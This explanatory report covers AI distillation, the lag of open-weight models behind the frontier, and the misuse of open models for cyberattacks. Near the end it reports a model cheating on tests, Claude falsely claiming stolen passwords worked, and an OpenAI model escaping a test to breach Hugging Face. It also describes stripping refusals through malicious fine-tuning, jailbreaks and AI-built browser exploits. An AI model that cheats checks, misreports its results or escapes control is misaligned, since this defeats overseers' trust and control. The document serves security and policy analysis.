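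The student model also has to be capable already. R1's distilled models got steadily worse as they got smaller, and the 1,000 examples used to train s1 barely improved models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Facts are still hard to copy, as they were for the imitation models of 2023. A hundred billion tokens is a large fine-tuning set, but it is less than 2% of the 6.1 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3.1.

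Moonshot had to pretrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model before it could make much use of anything copied from Fable 5. A start-up or a hobbyist could buy some of the same answers but has no comparable model to train on them, unless a company like Moonshot publishes one.

### The main reason, or one of several

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the answer. Mostly copied progress would support tighter American controls, while mostly original progress would mean Chinese companies deserve more credit from customers and investors. Anthropic also has a stake, as it was preparing to sell shares when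 Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well it could defend its lead against China.

Epoch AI's estimate is consistent with the official's claim. Savings in compute multiply, so the natural way to divide up a tenfold gap is by logarithms. A fourfold saving accounts for 60% of the gap (log 4 / log 10 = 0.60), and a twofold saving accounts for 30%. Epoch AI also considers distillation the most convincing of the explanations it examined for how companies with little compute keep up. Distillation could therefore be the largest single factor even if engineering explains a good deal of the gap.

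The evidence gives less support to the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. MiniMax and Z.ai use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be unexpected if their business were based on copying. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also learned to reason without solutions from a teacher model.

Timing also counts against the stronger claim. In SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinks from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grows to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before nearly all of the copying they describe. Chinese developers may have copied earlier undetected, and SCSP rightly says that copied progress cannot be distinguished from original work using benchmark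 scores.

Word choice is another kind of evidence, and it doesn't depend on a company's logs. Each model uses certain words and phrases especially often, and a model trained on its output tends to pick them up. Comparisons of these habits suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data. The web is also full of text written by chatbots, so a model can pick up another's habits without its developer intending it.

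Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a lot of time and compute, especially in programming and agentic tasks. They probably could not have used it nearly as well without strong models and large research teams of their own.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut these restrictions, because developers short of chips can draw on abilities that American companies used compute to create. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls. It says that much of the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories came from American models, and that people are wrong to take this progress as proof that the controls have failed. It adds that copying on this scale also requires advanced chips. A research centre at Fudan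 University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic used the dispute to stress the need for chip controls.

The last part of Anthropic's argument is weak if it refers to training on the copied answers. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 once on 100 billion tokens would take

6 × 37 billion parameters × 100 billion tokens = 2.2 × 10²² FLOP.

That is about half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's whole training. Chip controls would hardly slow this step. They matter much more for pretraining the student, reinforcement learning and serving customers, and distillation doesn't eliminate any of these steps. Distillation therefore makes the controls less effective but not useless. It also gives the United States a reason to care who can buy its models' outputs, which chip controls don't address.

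### What developers can do about it

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early results from several measures the company introduced that year, which cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The main target was Claude's written reasoning, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

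Even after that large reduction, a distiller may still collect as much as it needs. If MiniMax once had 100 billion tokens, a cut of 90% to 99% would leave 1 billion to 10 billion, and DeepSeek needed about 4 billion to distil R1. Training programming agents probably takes more data than training models for contest mathematics, so the cut may hinder distillers more than this comparison suggests. Distillers can also turn to other companies' models. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic urged other developers to build similar defences for this reason.

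Each measure also costs honest customers something:

- **Account checks.** Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. Genuine students and small companies now have more to prove before they can begin work.
- **Detection.** Automatic classifiers look for requests that resemble distillation and block them. EconoTimes reports that they block a harmless request less than 0.1% of the time. A developer whose program sends 10,000 requests a day could still lose up to ten of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost distillers money, and honest customers pay for the mistakes too.
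- **Hiding the reasoning.** A developer can give customers a summary of the model's working. In Anthropic's tests, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许. So summaries made the copy worse but left it quite capable. Customers lose a way to see how the model went wrong.
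- **Limits on editing a conversation.** On newer Claude models, many customers can no longer change the earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's help page accepts that such changes have legitimate uses, and some developers have had to rewrite their software.
- **Altered answers.** The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less. The Next Web objects that a customer under false suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This seems the most troubling of the measures, because a person whose request is blocked can at least complain.

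Blocking distillers also costs developers money. According to 许, Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' requests, which came to trillions of tokens. Distillers are paying customers until the developer closes their accounts, so a company that does nothing earns more in the short run, while its rivals bear part of the harm from distillation.

Kratsios expects better detection to weaken companies that depend on copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This effect would take time, because models already trained retain the capabilities they gained, and anyone can use published ones to train others.

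The surest defence against distillation is to keep a new model private for a while or sell it only to selected customers. MiniMax began copying a new version of Claude within a day of its release, so a three-month delay would probably set such a company back by about three months. Other customers would also have to wait, and the developer would earn less from the model in the months when it was furthest ahead.

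## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Most small teams start from weights that a larger company published, so the quality of those weights limits what they can achieve with cheap training. In 2026, researchers estimated that the best open-weight models were two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ mainly because researchers use different tests and measure the lag from different starting points.

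### Looking back and looking ahead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and the publication of the open model's weights. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on a common scale. For DeepSeek's R1, published on 20 January 2025, the lag is 130 days, counted from OpenAI's release of o1-preview.

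| Model | Developer | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag is shortest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If no better open model appeared between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the lag rose from 95 days in late July to about 194 in early November, then fell to 64.

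All of these figures look backwards. They give the age of the frontier level that open models have now reached. A start-up deciding whether to wait for an open model as good as today's best closed one needs a forward-looking figure, and nobody can measure that until the open model arrives. The two are equal only if open and closed models improve at the same speed:

looking back: lag = gap / speed of closed models

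looking ahead: time to catch up = gap / speed of open models.

Suppose closed models are 8 points ahead of open models on some index and gain 14 points a year. The lag is then 6.9 months, the time since closed models were at open models' current level. If open models gain only 10 points a year, they will need 9.6 months to reach closed models' current level, and closed models will have improved further by then.

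An average of the gaps that open models have already closed can also miss the longest gaps, because it leaves out those that are still open. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports an example from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. R1 came out four months after o1-preview but did not match it on these tasks, and no open model had done so 11 months after o1-preview's release.

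It is unclear whether open or closed models are improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. A larger forum study, described below, found that the gap had been growing since January 2025.

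### Three, four or six months

Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 index points, since January 2023. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model from its release until OpenAI released o1-mini.

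In a May 2026 update, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the year and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Open models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points.

The estimated lag depends on what "significantly" means. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamplings of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. An open model that is probably behind can therefore count as level, as Kimi K2.6 did when it scored 151.6 in April 2026, though Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. If an open model must have the higher score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

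The gap in points supports the longer figure. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 8 points are worth

8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months.

By the same conversion, the 5-point gap that Mozilla reports for 1 September, after K3's release, equals about 4.3 months. Epoch AI's two averages differ too little to show a trend, because four months is well inside the confidence interval for the earlier average.

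### Longer lags on private tests

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro with benchmark scores close to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, ran its own tests and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Its results for five benchmarks show where the two views part:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
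|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME mathematics (public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified software repairs (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. CAISI built it and has not published it, so no developer could have trained on it. CAISI also chose which benchmarks to use before seeing any results.

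To get a single lag from such mixed scores, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to mathematics, science, software, hacking and abstract reasoning. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, released within days of it, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

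The forum study found a similar split across 17 benchmarks. The researchers set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The researchers suspect that open developers tune their models to public tests or fail to remove test questions from their training data. They expect the lag on real work to be even longer, since even private benchmarks favour tasks that a program can check.

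Faulty hosting may explain some of the lag on private benchmarks. People who run these benchmarks often send their questions to an independent hosting company so that the model's developer never sees them. If the host's settings are wrong, the model looks worse than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on its own rented chips and reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. It still found a lag of eight months, so faulty hosting can't explain all of it.

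Estimates of how far Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trails the frontier depend on the tests used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, level with GPT-5.4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Even a small change in set-up can affect the results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

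Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed the frontier by about 7 months on a test few developers would think to prepare for, which involves reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A British government analysis, quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*, estimates the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months.

For a small team choosing a model, six to ten months is probably a better estimate of the lag than three. A team whose work closely resembles a public benchmark can expect a shorter lag.

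### Models that the public cannot use

These studies compare models that companies have released or publicly described. Leading companies usually finish a model before they sell it, and they keep some models private. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Measuring from the release instead of the announcement would make an open model that matched o3 look almost four months closer to the frontier.

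Open developers also hold models back, though usually for less time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to sell access to K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights. Raschka counts from the day the weights came out, which is the right date for someone who wants to download the model. A government comparing what American and Chinese laboratories can do would want to count from the day each company had a working model, which outsiders rarely know.

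The lag for open models is also easy to confuse with the lag for Chinese models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 4 to 14. Over most of that period, open models' average lag was about half as long, partly because Meta, an American company, released several of the best ones. By December 2026, Chinese open models had overtaken American ones, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Moonshot's.

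### When frontier performance reaches a gaming card

Few individuals can run a model with trillions of parameters, so the lag that matters to a hobbyist is longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the frontier with the best models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It drew a trend line through each group's scores and measured the average distance between the lines:

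| Measure | Lag of models that fit on one card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people vote between answers | 12.4 months |

To decide which models fit, Epoch AI started with the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. It subtracted about 7 for the model's record of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 for other software. Compressed weights take about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the largest model that fits has roughly

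(32 − 7 − 2) / 0.54 = 43 billion parameters,

which Epoch AI rounds down to 40 billion. Reasoning models often write far more than 8,000 tokens, however. At 20,000 tokens the record takes about 16 gigabytes, which leaves room for only about 26 billion parameters. An owner who wants long reasoning therefore has to use a smaller model and accept a longer lag.

Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer than the exam results suggest. The longest lag in the table, which is based on people's votes on LM Arena, fits that warning. But small models' LM Arena ratings were rising faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

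The 2026 evidence looks less favourable for models that run on limited hardware. Mozilla found that the best model for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index in September, while the best model for a single server scored 10 points below. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that fitting GLM-5.2's abilities onto one RTX 5090, a gaming card, would take about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already 3.4 to 6 months behind the frontier, so the total lag would be 21 to 24 months, about twice the longest lag in Epoch AI's 2025 table. The forecast is only one practitioner's guess.

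### Whether enhancements narrow the gap

A simple model can separate improvements that narrow the gap from those that leave it as it was. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and let each company's gain be the compute-equivalent gain of its enhancements, or 1 if it has none. Then

effective ratio = compute ratio × leader's gain / follower's gain.

To turn the ratio into time, assume that the leader's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by its gains from better methods, grows tenfold a year. A follower that is behind by a factor of 10 is then 12 months behind, and in general

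lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(effective ratio).

All the numbers here are illustrative:

| Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Effective ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 months |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 12 months |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 8.4 months |

An enhancement that everyone adopts improves all models but does not change the tenfold ratio between leader and follower. If the follower alone gets a fourfold gain, the lag falls from 12 months to about 5. Leaders can also use scaffolding, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning, so these belong in the second row. Distillation is the main candidate for the third row, since Epoch AI roughly estimates that it reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several.

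The assumed growth rate affects the lags in months but not the ratios. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. The lags of 12 and 4.8 months then shrink to 8.7 and 3.5 months.

The model overstates the benefit of copying in one respect. With a gain of 20, the follower would overtake the leader, but a follower that learns only from the leader's answers has no obvious way to get far ahead of it.

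### Checking the model against compute

The best comparison is between Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, and GPT-5, from August 2025, because both have training compute estimates. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. By these estimates, K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much compute. It scored 148.2 on the capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, which is nearly equal given the uncertainty in both scores.

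Part of the difference in compute is explained by timing. K2.5 came out 173 days later, and at a sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency, that is worth a factor of

6^(173/365) = 2.3.

The remaining factor is 11 / 2.3, or nearly 5. Moonshot may have gained it by distilling American models or by inventing better methods. The true factor may also be smaller, if K2.5 does better on public benchmarks than in ordinary use or if the estimate for GPT-5 is too high. A follower's gain of 4 is believable, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish it.

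Total spending gives a much larger ratio. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $357 million on research and development compute over the year that Denain and Wu examined. The ratio is more than 100, which would imply a two-year lag under the simple model, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about six months behind by CAISI's measure.

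The comparison is unfair because the periods differ and Anthropic's total includes the chips used to serve its customers. Still, it suggests that total spending is a poor input to the model. The compute that goes into a single released AI model differs much less between companies than their total budgets do.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It thinks a company with less compute could overtake its rivals only by inventing better methods. Such companies have some reason to be bolder, since a failed experiment costs less when the training run is small, and DeepSeek has produced several methods that others adopted. But companies with more compute can test more ideas and check whether a method still works at a large scale. The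 transformer and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of compute.

Epoch AI bases its conclusion partly on evidence that the gaps in compute and capability have both stayed roughly constant. That evidence would also fit followers having a steady advantage in efficiency. Compute alone clearly doesn't determine capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 86 times as much as K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower on the index.

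### Why the leaders could pull away

The compute ratio may grow. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a leader's compute grew fourfold a year and a follower's only twofold, the ratio would double every year. In the illustrative model, that would add 3.6 months to the lag each year.

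Chinese companies face export controls on chips, and China's own chip production is still behind, though the companies can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but it is less sure about the longer run. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI describes as Z.ai's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening.

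Leading companies can also use their best models to speed up their own research. Followers can do this with any model they can download or buy, but leaders have unreleased models and enough chips to run many more copies. In the simple model this raises the leader's gain, and if that gain doubles while the follower keeps its fourfold gain from copying, the lag grows from 4.8 months to 8.4. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected it to grow within a few years. Its simulations suggest a doubling in the speed of progress would show up on its index within two or three months.

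If the frontier advanced faster, the lag in months could stay the same while the difference in ability grew. A four-month lag is worth about 5 index points when the frontier gains 14 points a year, and about 9 when it gains 28. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *On Kimi K3*, which puts K3 at least four months behind, and probably six. That was a shorter lag than for earlier open models, but thezvi writes that "the months are denser now".

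### Who makes the best open models

The companies behind these short lags are large or well funded. Moonshot pretrained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world. Even Z.ai, which had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, had a market value of about $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI. Investors can pay for a great deal of pretraining that revenue does not yet cover.

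A university group that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a model about three months behind the frontier, by Raschka's measure, without paying to train it. With good data, the group might get the model to beat frontier models at one narrow task. But it has no cheap way to improve the model by three months' worth of progress at everything, because Moonshot needed a large programme of further training to do that.

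## Open-weight models in the hands of malicious actors

A criminal who downloads an open-weight model gets the same model as a university group, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. This raises three concerns. People can remove the model's refusals, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. They might also train it to be better at something dangerous than the published version, or use it to do real damage. Very good evidence shows that removing refusals is easy. The evidence on the other two concerns is mixed, and a high score on a hacking test does not show that anyone has committed a crime with the model.

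### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, by fine-tuning it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Few criminals have those resources, so the results are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

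The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and its scores on general tests held up. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking, on 264 challenges from security contests. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (versions of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

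Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the trained version exceeded the experts' baseline of 20%. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training for that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored below it on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

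Training barely changed the hacking scores. The trained model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. On simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Removing refusals gained nothing because the released model had never refused these hacking tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively with reinforcement learning, and Shao and colleagues found in mathematics that more of it adds little to such a model.

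OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. Wallace and colleagues used small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might do better. But they did no malicious fine-tuning on the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn against judging each release only by how little it adds to the previous one, since many small increases could still add up to a dangerous level.

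The study suggests that spending heavily on training is a poor way for an attacker to gain hacking ability. Waiting would have been cheaper, because less than a year later anyone could download a model that got about a third of the way through a simulated attack on a company network.

### How little the refusals protect

That model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them. It refused none of ten long tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested.

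The safety non-profit SaferAI got a starker result than CAISI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI's requests stated their malicious purpose, which probably explains most of the difference.

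Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was trained to reject malicious tasks and also had screening and monitoring. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic still got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack a browser.

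All these tests used only prompts. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines can remove the refusals altogether, as CAISI notes, and the download doesn't include the developer's screening and monitoring. The non-profit Far.ai also found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreak prompts for two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can fix such vulnerabilities for every user at once.

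### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

Once the refusals are gone, a model's usefulness to a malicious actor depends on its capabilities. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the strongest candidates among open models at the time.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks. Of these, 18 would suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten years. Each model got five attempts per task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

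The second part tested longer attacks on simulated networks. The main network has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

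AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long job. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared in testing.

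The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One run of 100 million tokens | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 (estimate) | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column compares each open model with the Claude model above it, on tasks that both solved every time.

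One Opus run costs as much as 71 runs of V4-Pro. If a cheap model had only a 3% chance of success per run, 71 independent runs would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. AISI's networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, but on a real network each failed attempt would give the owner another chance to notice. Wallace and colleagues made the same point about gpt-oss, which they estimated would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Mass repetition suits an attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws, because nobody is watching.

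### GLM-5.3 and a lag of six to seven months

In CAISI's tests, as in AISI's, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6. The best closed models were well ahead of both. ExploitBench gives models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and scores how far they get towards full control.

| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | April | 57% | CAISI |
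| GPT-5.5 | closed | April | 41% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | May | 38% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | open | June | 21% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | July | 77% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | open | July | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | open | August | 54% | Z.ai |

Z.ai's figures, which come from a summary by Tabbit, call for some caution, but Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was only three points above CAISI's. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

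Z.ai expected additional training to make its model better at finding flaws, but the model also got better at exploiting them. The company admitted that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". So post-training can raise hacking ability a lot, even though it did little for gpt-oss. In this case, a large developer did the training on its own model, and attackers got the result for free.

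Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems, found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Cheating can raise a model's score above its actual ability.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) compares open and closed models on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that covers only security tests. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

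This lag looks longer than AISI's mainly because of when Epoch AI measured it. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been out for about a month and a half, and the lag had grown by the same amount. At the end of August, the same comparison would have given a lag of roughly five months.

### Exploits for $1,000 each

Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on real-world software, the Firefox browser. Mozilla often publishes the code that fixes a Firefox security flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 took advantage of this interval, known as the patch gap, to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it produced a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.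 The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

That is very fast by past standards. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. Attackers used to be limited by a shortage of people who could work backwards from a fix to the flaw.

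Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions, including early experiments and a realistic offline copy of the environment. An attacker starting from nothing would pay some of these costs once and could then reuse the set-up for every new release. Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 on Google Chrome and failed to break into it, though they don't rule out success with better prompts or a stronger open model.

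GLM-5.3 compromised the newest Firefox versions only because it also used a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the flaw and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make later attempts harder. This attack is still a clear advance on the exploits an earlier Claude model built for Firefox. According to Anthropic, the browser's other defences would have stopped those exploits.

### What attackers have done so far

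An exploit is one part of an attack. The Firefox attacker still has to get people to visit the page and then profit from the files. Lambert (2026) stresses the first of these steps in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Anthropic adds that attackers need time to find targets and avoid detection.

The best-documented cases of AI-run attacks involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The group broke into a small number of them, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) counts this as the first large-scale espionage campaign that AI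 conducted almost entirely. Its next example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The intruder was an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test, so neither an open-weight model nor a malicious person was behind it.

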